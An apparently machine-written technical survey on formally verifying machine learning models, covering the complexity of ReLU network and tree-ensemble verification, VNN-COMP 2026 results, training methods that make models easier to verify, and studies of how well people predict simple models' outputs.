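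## Computing a proof from the model's structure

A model with a very low calculated failure rate can still fail. An auditor who has the model's parameters can instead use formal verification to try to prove that it has no failures. The computation can take anywhere from under a second to longer than anyone can wait, depending on the form of the model and on what the auditor asks.

### Looking for a counterexample

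The auditor specifies a region of inputs, such as all applicants with incomes between 20,000 and 40,000, and a failure, such as a score too low for approval. The verifier, a computer program, determines whether any input in the region leads to the failure. Any such input is a counterexample, and anyone can confirm it by running the model. If there is no counterexample, the model never fails in this way within the region. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) studies the problem of deciding whether a counterexample exists when the region and the failure are described by linear inequalities.

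Many neural networks consist of ReLUs (rectified linear units), which add up their weighted inputs and replace a negative sum with zero. Suppose a tiny network takes an applicant's income *x* and savings *y*, both in units of 10,000, and has two ReLUs:

*a* = max(0, *x* + *y* − 1)

*b* = max(0, *x* − *y* − 2)

The model approves the applicant if the score *a* − *b* is above zero. The auditor wants to prove that it approves every applicant with *x* between 2 and 4 and *y* between 0 and 1.

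Each of the two ReLUs is either on (passing on its sum) or off, which gives four cases. In each case the network is a linear formula, and linear programming, a standard and fast method, can find the lowest score. But the number of cases doubles with every additional ReLU, so ten ReLUs have 1,024 cases and 300 have about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Verifiers avoid most of these cases by calculating bounds. The sum that arrives at *a* is at least 2 + 0 − 1 = 1, so *a* is always on, which eliminates two of the four cases. The sum that arrives at *b* lies between −1 and 2, so *b* may be on or off. Since *a* is at least 1 and *b* is at most 2, the score is at least −1, which is too weak for a proof. The bound is loose because it combines the smallest *a*, which occurs at an income of 20,000, with the largest *b*, which occurs at 40,000, and no applicant has both incomes.

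Splitting on *b* solves the problem. If *b* is off, the score is *x* + *y* − 1, which is at least 1. If *b* is on, the score is (*x* + *y* − 1) − (*x* − *y* − 2) = 2*y* + 1, which is also at least 1. The network therefore approves everyone in the region.

Larger verifiers repeat these steps in a method called branch and bound. They calculate bounds, then split the problem in two, either on an undecided ReLU or by cutting the region. They then calculate tighter bounds for each half and drop any branch where the bounds prove the property.

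The number of ReLUs thus matters more than the number of parameters. Sälzer and Lange show that if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, verification takes polynomial time, however large the rest of the network is. A longer version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022), extends this to units whose response consists of any fixed number of straight pieces.

### Why small networks can be hard

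Verification is NP-complete if the number of ReLUs can grow. It is NP-hard, so no fast method is known, but a counterexample is easy to check once found. Katz and colleagues published this claim in 2017 with a flawed proof. Part of their network was supposed to force each input close to 0 or 1, but it also accepted values in between. Sälzer and Lange repaired the proof and showed that the problem is still NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

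Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to make every clause true by choosing "true" or "false" for each letter. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each letter. For each input *x* it calculates

max(0, ½ − *x*) + max(0, *x* − ½),

which is the distance of *x* from ½. This distance reaches its maximum of ½ only if *x* is exactly 0 or 1. For the clause above, the network also has a ReLU that calculates

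max(0, 1 − A − B − (1 − C)).

When the inputs are 0 or 1, a clause's ReLU is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. The output is the sum of the distances minus the sum of the clause ReLUs. With *n* letters, the output reaches *n*/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true, so it can equal *n*/2 exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A puzzle with 20 letters and 80 clauses needs only 120 ReLUs.

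Sälzer and Lange prove that verification remains NP-hard even for networks whose weights and biases can only be one negative number, zero or one positive number. It is also hard if each ReLU has only one input, provided the network can have many outputs.

Limiting the number of inputs does help if the network is also shallow. With two inputs and one hidden layer, each ReLU switches on or off along a straight line in the plane. A hundred ReLUs therefore divide the plane into at most 5,051 pieces, so the verifier needs at most 5,051 linear programs instead of 2¹⁰⁰. With d inputs, the maximum number of pieces grows as the dth power of the number of ReLUs. A hundred ReLUs can produce about 79 million pieces with five inputs, and about 7 × 10²⁰ with the lender's 20 features.

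A deep network can be hard to verify even with one input and one output. Two ReLUs are enough to fold the interval from 0 to 1 in half and stretch it back to its original length:

fold(*x*) = 2 · max(0, *x*) − 4 · max(0, *x* − ½).

Each further fold doubles the number of pieces, so 20 folds produce more than a million. Before each fold, the value being folded is either above or below ½, which gives one yes-or-no answer. A single input can therefore encode all the answers for a 3-SAT puzzle, and later layers can then check the clauses as before.

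### One tree is easy and many trees are hard

A decision tree avoids these difficulties because each leaf corresponds to a box of inputs. The box starts as the full range of every feature, and each test on the path to the leaf narrows the range of one feature. If a tree tests whether income is above 30,000 and then whether debts are above 10,000, the leaf reached by "yes" and then "no" covers incomes above 30,000 and debts of at most 10,000.

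To prove that the tree approves everyone in a region that is also a box, the verifier checks that no refusing leaf's box overlaps the region. Two boxes overlap only if their ranges overlap on every feature, so the work grows at most in proportion to the number of nodes times the number of features. For the lender's million-leaf tree, with 2,097,151 nodes and 20 features, that is about 42 million steps, which take an ordinary computer less than a second. Trees of this size have the highest possible capacity, so capacity is a very poor guide to how much computation a proof takes.

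Some properties take longer to prove. To prove that a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal, for example, a simple verifier compares each approving leaf with each refusing leaf. A tree with 1,000 leaves has at most 250,000 such pairs, so the calculation is still easy.

A sum of trees is much harder to verify than a single tree. A boosted model's score depends on one leaf from every tree, and 200 trees of 16 leaves each have about 10²⁴¹ combinations of leaves. Most are impossible because their boxes don't overlap, but finding the worst of the rest is still NP-hard. The 3-SAT puzzle again gives a short proof. Each clause becomes a tree that tests at most three variables and scores 1 if the clause is true and 0 otherwise. The total can equal the number of clauses only if the puzzle has a solution.

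If the model has only a few trees, the verifier can try every combination of one leaf from each tree. Two trees with 1,000 leaves each have a million combinations. Each additional tree of that size multiplies the number by 1,000, so this approach soon becomes impractical as the model grows.

Even an ensemble of trees with only one split each can be hard to verify, depending on the region of inputs. If each feature can vary within its own range, the verifier finds the worst value of each feature separately and adds up the scores, which is fast. The same method works for any additive model, in which each feature contributes to the score independently. But an auditor may want to know whether errors in an application could reverse the decision if they add up to no more than a certain total. Moving a feature past a cut-off uses up part of that total and changes the score, so the verifier has to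 find the most damaging set of changes that fits within the total. This is the knapsack problem, which is NP-complete but manageable when the amounts are small whole numbers.

Linear rules that are easy to verify separately can be hard to verify together, for a similar reason. Suppose a lender approves only applicants who pass two linear rules on yes-or-no features. One rule requires the weights of the "yes" answers to add up to at least 1,000,003, and the other requires them to add up to at most 1,000,003. To find out whether the lender would ever approve anyone, the verifier has to determine whether some of the weights add up to exactly 1,000,003, which is another NP-complete problem.

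### Readable models and hard questions

Barceló and colleagues proposed comparing the interpretability of models by computing time. They worked out how hard several questions are to answer for linear rules, decision trees and neural networks with yes-or-no features. In the table, "fast" means that a polynomial-time method exists, and "hard" means that none exists under standard assumptions.

| Question about one applicant | Linear rule | Decision tree | Neural network |
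|---|---|---|---|
| Do these known answers settle the decision? | fast | fast | hard |
| What is the smallest number of changes that would reverse it? | fast | fast | hard |
| What is the smallest set of answers that settles it? | fast | hard | harder still |
| How many ways of completing the form lead to approval? | hard | fast | hard |

For a linear rule, the smallest set of answers that settles an approval is easy to find. The verifier ranks the answers by how much the score could fall if each one changed, then keeps answers, starting from the top, until the rest can no longer reverse the decision.

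In a tree, each answer rules out some of the leaves with the opposite decision, and the verifier needs the fewest answers that together rule out all of them. This resembles choosing the smallest team whose members together speak every language on a list, which is an NP-hard problem. A computer may therefore take very long to find the shortest complete reason for refusing an applicant, even though she can easily follow her own path through the tree.

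The last question reverses the order, because it is easier to answer for a tree than for a linear rule. Each approving leaf of a tree covers a known number of completed forms, and the verifier can add these numbers. For a linear rule, the verifier has to count all the combinations of weights whose total exceeds the cut-off, which is hard when the weights have many digits. But if each of the lender's 20 weights takes only eight bits, there are at most 5,101 possible totals. The verifier can keep a tally of how many forms produce each total and update it one feature at a time, in roughly 100,000 additions. If all possible applicants are equally common, doing this separately for each group gives the exact parity gap.

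So neither linear rules nor trees are easier to analyse in general. For networks, finding the smallest sufficient set is harder than an ordinary NP-complete problem because even checking whether a proposed set is sufficient is hard.

### What verifiers can do in practice

These results describe the worst case, and real networks may be much easier to verify. The best evidence comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers that began in 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results from July 2026. The organisers ran 13 verifiers on cloud computers of equal cost. For each network and property, a verifier had to prove the property or find a counterexample within a time limit.

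The main track had 3,373 of these problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines fast bounds with branch and bound, solved 3,164 of them, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. The table gives its results on seven of the 24 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Property | Solved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | turn advice follows safety rules | 186 of 186 | mostly under 3 s |
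| Encoded 3-SAT puzzles | 100–35,000 | 2–100 | puzzle has no solution | 100 of 100 | mostly under 1 s |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | output stays above or below a limit | 32 of 32 | 8 s or less for the largest |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | label survives small pixel changes | 18 of 18 | 9–26 s for 15, about 18 min for 3 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | label survives small pixel changes | 177 of 200 | 100 s limit |
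| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | label survives small pixel changes | 123 of 200 | 100 s limit |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | label survives small pixel changes | 36 of 45 | mostly under 6 s |

The aircraft networks have 300 ReLUs each. The original verification took from seconds to days, and some cases never finished. In 2026, three verifiers solved all 186 cases within a limit of about two minutes per case.

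The 3-SAT puzzles use a construction much like Sälzer and Lange's, with a single hidden layer, and four verifiers solved all of them. This is consistent with NP-hardness, which concerns how the work grows in the worst case, because these puzzles were random and small, with at most 100 letters.

A baseline called SuperSimple shows roughly how much branching matters. It searches for counterexamples and calculates bounds, but never splits a problem into cases. It solved 1,551 problems, nearly half of the total, but found only 544 proofs, about a quarter as many as the winner.

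For the vision transformers, a verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, usually in about a second. That result deserves caution because the benchmark's designers had removed most cases with a known counterexample, so a verifier that wrongly reports proofs could score well. On other benchmarks, ACT received ten penalties for incorrect or unsupported answers.

### What makes a network hard to verify

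The number of parameters alone predicts little about how hard a network is to verify in these benchmarks. The winner solved every problem for the 138-million-parameter VGG-16, but only 62% of those for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. In another benchmark, on the stability of a drone's controller, the network has just 275 parameters. Two verifiers solved all 80 problems, but the third-best solved only nine.

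But comparisons between benchmarks can mislead because their designers chose the problems differently. For the transformers, they left out cases that a basic bounding method could already prove. For VGG-16, some problems allow changes to only one pixel, so most of the 150,528 inputs stay fixed. How many inputs can vary, and by how much, therefore matters more than the total number of inputs.

Pairs of image classifiers that differ only in width give a fairer test of size, and they show that extra width can double the number of timeouts or make no difference. Ladner and colleagues report results for α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. For pixel changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, it ran out of time on 6.6% of the images with the ordinary network and 14.3% with the wide one. On TinyImageNet,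 the figures were 2.4% and 4.0%. For CIFAR-10 networks trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, both figures were 1.3%.

Training also affected the results for those last networks. Verification timed out less often on them than on the networks trained for smaller changes, even though it had to cover changes four times as large. But they classified only about 57% of the images correctly, compared with about 84% for the others.

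Architecture also affects how hard it is to compute a proof. Tight bounds are harder to calculate for transformer operations such as softmax, which turns scores into proportions, than for ReLUs. The traffic sign networks are simple in one respect, since nearly all their weights are +1 or −1, but no verifier proved any property of them. Verifiers found counterexamples in 36 cases, and the other nine remained unsolved.

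The best explanation for most of these differences is how many on/off cases remain undecided after bounding, and how loose the bounds are. The ReluSplitter benchmark supports this view directly. It includes networks rewritten to compute exactly the same function, but with undecided ReLUs where the originals had ReLUs that were always on or always off within the region. This can make the proof harder without changing the model's behaviour. The top two verifiers still solved all 120 problems in the benchmark, a mix of original and rewritten networks, while the next three solved 90%, 90% and 78%.

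To gauge how long a full search might take, an auditor can first run the bounding step alone, which is usually fast, and count the undecided ReLUs. The competition didn't test how well this count predicts the total time, and the count wouldn't apply to networks built from other kinds of unit.

### How much a proof covers

Most of the image benchmarks test whether a classifier keeps the right label when every pixel changes slightly. For the transformers, the limit is 1/255 of the brightness range, a change that nobody would notice. Each proof covers small changes to only one image. Even the ordinary CIFAR-10 network for changes of 2/255 classifies 83.5% of test images correctly, but its label was proven correct under all such changes for only 66%.

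A larger region doesn't solve this, because the auditor has to describe it mathematically, and "all photographs of a stop sign" is not a set of linear inequalities on pixels. The aircraft networks suit this method better, since their five inputs have clear physical meanings and the safety rules cover whole ranges of flight situations.

Verification is harder still for language. In one benchmark, a classifier must recognise when people ask a chatbot if it is human, or ask for medical advice that could be risky. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The verifier then checks a small network of about 4,000 parameters on boxes that contain a sentence and its rephrasings. The winning verifier proved the property for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in 662. But a counterexample may be a list of numbers that no sentence would produce, and a proof does not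 cover rephrasings outside the box or faults in the language model.

Many of the properties that matter to the lender's regulator compare two applicants, for example two who are identical except that one has a higher income. These properties involve running the same network twice, which the competition's older standard format couldn't describe directly. A new version, released in 2026, can. The parity gap doesn't fit this kind of specification at all, because it depends on who applies. Even if a verifier proves that no applicant's decision depends on group membership alone, the approval rates of the two groups may still differ widely.

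The auditor must also trust the verifier. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, received 94 penalties for incorrect answers or missing counterexamples, and even the winner received one. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and it received no penalties. Rounding errors are another problem, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds its numbers. The competition doesn't yet require verifiers to supply a proof that a separate, simpler program could check, but Ladner and colleagues describe this as a longer-term goal.

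## Models trained so that software can verify them

A developer who knows that software will have to verify a model can train the model so that the proof is easy. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) calls this verifiable learning and applies it to ensembles of decision trees that vote. The authors check robustness, meaning that the model classifies a test case correctly and no permitted change to the case reverses the result. Checking this is NP-complete for ordinary ensembles, but restricting where the trees can place their cut-offs reduces the work to little more than one visit to each node.

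### Keeping the cut-offs apart

In their example, three trees test the same feature, with cut-offs at 10, 12 and 17, and an attacker can raise or lower the feature by up to 2. All three trees correctly classify a case with the value 11. Lowering the value to 9 flips the first tree's vote, and raising it to 13 flips the second tree's. No single value flips both, and the attacker can't reach the third cut-off, so the majority vote stays correct. A verifier that checked each tree separately would find that the attacker can flip two of the three trees and wrongly conclude that the attack succeeds.

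The second and third trees can't cause this error in the verifier's result. Their cut-offs are 5 apart, more than twice the permitted change, so no value is close enough to both. The attacker can flip only the second tree from a starting value of 14, only the third from 16, and neither from 15.

Calzavara and colleagues call an ensemble "large-spread" if, whenever two different trees test the same feature, their cut-offs are more than 2*k* apart, where *k* is the largest permitted change. Each feature can then affect at most one tree's vote, so attacks on different trees use different features and the attacker can combine them freely. Moving the first cut-off from 10 to 7 would make the example large-spread.

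To verify such an ensemble, the software finds, for each tree, the smallest change that flips it. If the limit *k* applies to each feature separately, the software then counts the trees that a change within *k* can flip. An attack on 101 trees succeeds exactly when that count is at least 51. If the limit applies to the total change, the software adds up the 51 smallest changes and compares the sum with *k*. For *m* trees with *N* nodes in all, this takes time proportional to *N* + *m* log *m*. An ensemble of 101 trees, each six questions deep, has at most 12,827 nodes but about 10¹⁸² combinations of leaves.

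An auditor with the model's file can confirm that it is large-spread by sorting the cut-offs for each feature and comparing neighbours. Training such a model is harder. Picking a large-spread set of a given size from existing trees is NP-hard. In the ordinary forests that Calzavara and colleagues trained, any two trees broke the large-spread rule because they used the same important features with nearly the same cut-offs. Their training program therefore selects trees with few conflicts and moves the conflicting cut-offs apart by random amounts.

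The table gives their results for 101 trees of depth six and the largest change they tested, which was 0.0006 per feature for Webspam and 0.015 for the other datasets. Robust accuracy is the share of test cases that the model classifies correctly under every permitted change. The last column gives the longest training time for each dataset.

| Dataset | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: large-spread | Robust accuracy: ordinary | Robust accuracy: large-spread | Training time |
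|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (T-shirts or dresses) | 96% | 92% | 50–52% | 89% | 113 s |
| MNIST (handwritten 2s or 6s) | 99% | 99% | 62–72% | 94% | 137 s |
| REWEMA (malware) | 98% | 88% | 78% | 88% | 13 s |
| Webspam (spam pages) | 94% | 85% | 81% | 82% | 1,835 s |

Calzavara and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as acceptable. Accuracy did not fall on MNIST, but the malware detector's error rate rose from 2% to 12%, and it was 11% even for the smallest change they tested. An ordinary forest of 25 shallower trees also had a 12% error rate on the malware dataset, so the restriction cancelled nearly all the benefit of using a larger ensemble. The restricted models gave less weight to a few numerical features that were informative in the ordinary models.

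They compared verification times only on MNIST. Their program verified about 4,200 test images in 129 seconds, using 0.03 GB of memory. SILVA, a verifier for tree ensembles of any kind, took 14,448 seconds and up to 64 GB on the ordinary forest, and gave no answer for 190 images. If each of those images used its full limit of 60 seconds, they account for 11,400 seconds of the total, and the speed-up on the other images was closer to 25 times than to the reported 112. But SILVA left 166 images unsolved even with ten minutes each, and for those only the restricted model produced an answer.

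The rule would severely restrict a model built on the lender's 20 yes-or-no features. If an applicant can change an answer from "no" to "yes", two trees can't both test the same feature, because there is no room to move their cut-offs apart. The lender could therefore have at most 20 trees that test at least one feature.

### Boosted trees

The trees in a boosted model contribute scores instead of votes. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) shows that the same rule makes these models easy to verify when the limit on the attacker applies to each feature separately. The attacker can then push every tree to its worst reachable leaf at the same time, so the verifier adds up the scores of those leaves, which takes time proportional to the number of nodes.

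Verifying even a large-spread model remains NP-hard if the attacker has a total budget to divide among the features, because the verifier must again solve the knapsack problem. Calzavara and colleagues solve it with a table of whole-number budgets, which is fast when the numbers are small.

| Dataset | Permitted change | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: large-spread | Time for 500 cases: ordinary | Time for 500 cases: large-spread |
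|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | every feature by 0.015 | 97% | 97% | 3,448 s | 4 s |
| MNIST | every feature by 0.03 | 99% | 99% | 3 s | 3 s |
| Webspam | every feature by 0.0008 | 99% | 99% | 2,142 s | 4 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | any three features | 97% | 96% | 23 s | 1 s |
| MNIST | any three features | 99% | 99% | 23 s | 1 s |
| Webspam | any three features | 99% | 96% | 902 s | 2 s |

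The accuracy figures compare the best model of each kind, whereas the times compare ensembles of equal size.

Boosting removed most of the capability loss. On Webspam, the restricted forest had lost nine percentage points, but the restricted boosted model lost none when the limit applied to each feature. This is probably because boosting trains each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones, so later trees can make up for a cut-off that the rule excludes. The three-point loss in the last row occurs because, if the attacker can change a feature by any amount, no distance between cut-offs is large enough, so different trees can't share any feature.

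The MNIST results show that the restriction may also be unnecessary. SILVA verified the ordinary model as quickly as the specialised program verified the restricted one, and for the smallest change it was faster, taking one second instead of 13. Calzavara and colleagues have no clear explanation for this.

### Networks with fewer undecided units

For neural networks, the idea goes back at least to Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues' *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018). They began with adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it. This makes the network more robust but leaves it very hard to verify.

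Researchers first made the weights sparse by penalising large weights during training and setting the smallest ones to zero. This left fewer variables in the verifier's linear programs. They then removed ReLUs that were nearly always on or nearly always off in the training data.

Finally, they penalised ReLUs that the verifier would have to split on. A ReLU is stable for an image if it stays on, or stays off, under every permitted change. If the number arriving at it lies between *l* and *u*, the penalty is

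−tanh(1 + *u* × *l*).

In the two-ReLU lending network from the previous section, the ReLU that is always on has a range of 1 to 4, so its penalty is −tanh(5), close to the lower limit of −1. The undecided ReLU has a range of −1 to 2, so its penalty is −tanh(−1), or about 0.76. Training lowers the penalty and so moves ranges away from zero.

The table shows the effect on MNIST, this time with all ten digits and changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. Each row adds a step to the one above.

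| Training | Accuracy | Proven robust | Average solving time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 99.17% | 19.00% | 2,970 s |
| Sparse weights | 98.99% | 89.13% | 11.7 s |
| Some ReLUs removed | 98.94% | 91.58% | 6.4 s |
| Stability penalty | 98.68% | 94.33% | 0.49 s |

The first row covers only 100 images, with a limit of an hour each instead of two minutes, but sparsity still clearly saved far more time than stability did. Across three sizes of change on MNIST, the stability penalty made solving 4 to 13 times faster and reduced accuracy by less than half a percentage point. These times exclude the 4 to 10 seconds the verifier needed to set up each problem. With setup included, the 13-fold gain shrinks to less than fourfold.

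The gains were smaller and the losses larger on CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs. Solving became 1.6 to 3.7 times faster. For changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range, accuracy fell from 64.6% to 61.1%, and the share of images proven robust hardly changed. For changes of up to 8/255, accuracy fell from 50.7% to 40.5%, but the share proven robust rose from 7.1% to 20.3%, mainly because the verifier finished more often.

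Networks for physical systems can have a better trade-off between accuracy and verification time. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, trained networks to classify the operating states of a power grid as safe or unsafe. For a small grid with three generators and a wind farm, setting 80% of the weights to zero reduced accuracy from 98.3% to 97.8%. The average time to find how far a state could change without changing its classification fell from 5.5 seconds to 0.3. For a larger grid, with a network of 400 ReLUs, the verifier produced no answer in 50 minutes when the network had all its weights. With 80% of them set to zero, it took 22 seconds, and accuracy on new cases rose from 99.3% to 99.7%.

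Verification can also help recover lost accuracy. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis used the verifier to find 1,152 misclassified states close to the small grid's training data, added them to that data and retrained the sparse network. Its accuracy rose from 97.8% to 99.5%. These searches would have taken much longer on the dense network.

### Training against the verifier's own bounds

Certified training uses the verifier's bounds during training. The most common way to compute them is interval bound propagation (IBP), which tracks only a lower and an upper bound on each unit's output. In the small lending network, IBP gave a lower bound of −1 on the score, which is too weak to prove that the network approves everyone with an income from 20,000 to 40,000 and savings up to 10,000.

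Suppose training reduces the weight of the second ReLU from 1 to ¼. The same calculation now gives 1 − ¼ × 2 = 0.5, which proves the property without any splitting. But the change affects people outside the region. Someone who earns 40,000 and is overdrawn by 10,000 used to score 2 − 3 = −1, a refusal. She now scores 2 − ¾ = 1.25, so the network approves her. If the refusal was correct, the network has become easier to verify but less accurate.

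Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives the loosest bounds of the standard methods, yet networks trained with it do better than networks trained with tighter bounds. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) attributes this to the loose bounds changing more smoothly with the weights, which makes them easier to train on.

The best recent methods mix IBP with adversarial training. Two methods from 2026 also use an adversarially trained network, the teacher, to guide the training of the network to be verified, the student. De Palma's CC-Dist trains the student to bring its internal activity on altered images closer to the teacher's on the originals. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) presents AD-CERT, which compares the networks' output probabilities instead.

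In the next table, certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that no permitted change alters the label. The "adversarial" rows show De Palma's teacher networks, whose certified accuracy was measured on only the first 500 images.

| Images and change | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
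| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarial | 88.2% | 1.2% | search, up to 600 s per image |
| | CC-Dist | 81.6% | 64.6% | search, up to 600 s per image |
| | AD-CERT | 79.2% | 65.1% | search with α,β-CROWN |
| | IBP alone | 67.5% | 56.0% | not comparable |
| | SortNet | 67.7% | 56.9% | limits built into the network |
| | Xiao and colleagues | 61.1% | 45.9% | 13.5 s average solving time |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial | 78.2% | 0.0% | search, up to 600 s per image |
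| | CC-Dist | 55.1% | 35.5% | search, up to 600 s per image |
| | AD-CERT | 53.7% | 35.8% | search with α,β-CROWN |
| | SortNet | 54.8% | 40.4% | limits built into the network |
| | Xiao and colleagues | 40.5% | 20.3% | 22.3 s average solving time |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Adversarial | 47.2% | 17.4% | search, up to 600 s per image |
| | CC-Dist | 43.8% | 27.9% | search, up to 600 s per image |
| | AD-CERT | 40.1% | 28.2% | search with α,β-CROWN |
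| | SortNet | 25.7% | 18.2% | limits built into the network |

With CC-Dist, making the network verifiable reduced accuracy by about seven percentage points for changes of 2/255 and by 23 points for changes of 8/255. The total loss of accuracy is larger, because training the teachers for robustness had already made them less accurate. The best unrestricted classifiers label about 99% of CIFAR-10 correctly.

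The two newest methods have nearly the same certified accuracy, and CC-Dist is more accurate. When Melis and colleagues ran CC-Dist themselves at 2/255, they found a gap of more than five points in certified accuracy, but they acknowledge that more tuning might have narrowed it.

Verification can still fail after such training. For about 6% of the CIFAR-10 images at a perturbation size of 2/255, standard attacks did not make De Palma's student network misclassify the image, but the verifier could not prove robustness within its ten-minute limit.

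The developer mainly gains proof of robustness, not more robustness. At 2/255, De Palma's teacher still labelled 73.3% of the images correctly under a standard set of attacks, compared with 70.7% for the student. The teacher may well be more robust, but for most of its images the verifier could neither find an attack nor rule one out. Someone who worries about attacks not yet invented therefore has a reason to accept the student's lower accuracy, though someone who trusts tests against known attacks would choose the teacher.

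Too much emphasis on the bounds also reduces the number of proofs. Training with IBP alone gives a certified accuracy of 56.0% at 2/255, nine points below AD-CERT, because a proof counts only if the predicted label is right. When Melis and colleagues lowered the weight of the IBP term on TinyImageNet, accuracy rose steadily, while certified accuracy rose at first and then collapsed.

### Networks with built-in sensitivity limits

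Some networks can be verified without a search because their design limits how fast the output can change. A network is 1-Lipschitz for the changes considered here if altering every pixel by at most ε alters each score by at most ε. In such a network, no permitted change can overturn a label that leads by more than 2ε, so the auditor can verify an image by running the network once and checking the gap between the top two scores.

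The limit comes from the operations inside the network, such as taking the largest of several numbers. If none of the numbers changes by more than ε, the largest can't either, and this holds however many such operations the network chains together. SortNet uses a more flexible operation, in which each unit sorts its inputs and adds them up with weights whose absolute values total at most 1.

Such limits suit some tasks much better than others. SortNet has the highest certified accuracy in the table for the larger changes on CIFAR-10, almost five points above the best ReLU network, and loses hardly any accuracy compared with that network. It is about eight points behind for the smaller changes and about ten points behind on TinyImageNet. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations for the larger changes.

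### Trees that imitate neural controllers

A developer can also train an unrestricted network and then replace it with a model that is easier to verify. VIPER, a method that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published in 2018, does this for controllers, which repeatedly choose an action as a situation develops. It trains a decision tree to copy a network's actions, including in situations that arise only when the tree is in control. It gives more weight to situations where a wrong action would do the most damage.

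The trees performed as well as the original networks on three tasks, and the researchers proved a different property of each tree. The tree for a toy version of the video game Pong never loses. The tree for balancing a pole on a moving cart is stable. The tree for Atari's Pong is robust to small changes in its inputs, which were quantities such as the ball's position and speed rather than screen pixels.

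These tasks have few inputs, which suits trees. A tree tests one input at a time, so it is poorly suited to rules that combine several. Suppose a network steers left whenever one input exceeds another, and both vary evenly between 0 and 1. A tree can approximate the diagonal boundary by dividing one input into strips and setting a cut-off for the other in each strip. With *n* strips of equal width, it is wrong in 1/(4*n*) of situations, so an error rate of 1% takes 25 strips, or 50 leaves. A single weighted sum would express the rule exactly. The number of leaves can grow exponentially with the number of inputs a rule combines, so trees are likely to do worse at controlling a robot with many joints, or at any task where the input is an image.

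A proof about the tree also says nothing about the network it copies. The developer has to use the tree itself, including its errors.

### Same size, different structure

Some of these models are easier to verify because they are smaller. Removing 80% of a network's weights makes it simpler in an obvious sense, and Xiao and colleagues suspect that their methods work partly by compressing networks that were larger than necessary.

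Size can't explain the largest differences, though. De Palma's teachers and students have the same seven-layer architecture. On the same 500 CIFAR-10 images, with changes of up to 2/255, the verifier proved the teacher robust on 1.2% of images and the student on 64.4%. The large-spread forests also had the same number of trees and the same maximum depth as the ordinary ones. Low capacity doesn't explain why they are fast to verify, either. The large-spread rule only concerns cut-offs in different trees, so a single tree of any size satisfies it, including the lender's tree with a million leaves.

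The trained networks are simple in a narrower sense, and only near particular inputs. If every ReLU is stable for an image, the network is a single linear formula for all permitted changes to that image. Xiao and colleagues expect a network with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of them unstable, to be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs, all unstable. The network as a whole may still be as large and as hard to read as before.

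How easily a model can be verified also depends on the method of proof. Xiao and colleagues cite an experiment with two early certification methods, each with its own training procedure. Each method worked much less well on networks trained for the other. If both procedures had simply produced simpler networks, either method should have benefited. The difficulty of verifying large-spread boosted trees similarly depends on the question being asked. Verification is easy when the attacker's change to each feature is limited separately, but NP-hard when the limit is on the total change.

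The developer therefore has to know before training how large a change the auditor will ask about. A forest whose cut-offs are just far enough apart for changes of 0.005 is no longer guaranteed to be quick to verify if the auditor later asks about 0.015. Retraining it for the larger change can reduce accuracy further, as on Fashion-MNIST, where accuracy fell from 96% to 92%.

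## Models simple enough for people to read

Software can prove only the properties that an auditor writes down. A person reading a model may also notice faults that nobody thought to specify, such as a weight that makes no sense, and this is much of the appeal of readable models in lending and medicine. But auditors mainly need to notice when a model's output is wrong, and in experiments simple models have helped people with this much less reliably than with working out what the model will output for a given case.

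### Predicting the output

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people online to work through models by hand. Each participant received a decision tree drawn as a flow chart, and a logistic regression and a small neural network written as fill-in-the-blank arithmetic. The models used two to five features of invented data, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants first worked out a model's yes-or-no output for one case, then said what it would be after a small change to one feature. The researchers analysed the answers of the 930 people who passed an addition test and said they had tried properly.

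| Model | First output correct | Output after the change correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Small neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would give about 50% on each question and 25% on both. When a feature changed, participants did no better than chance at predicting the network's output. On the first question, the difference between the logistic regression and the network was not statistically significant, perhaps because the two exercises looked much the same.

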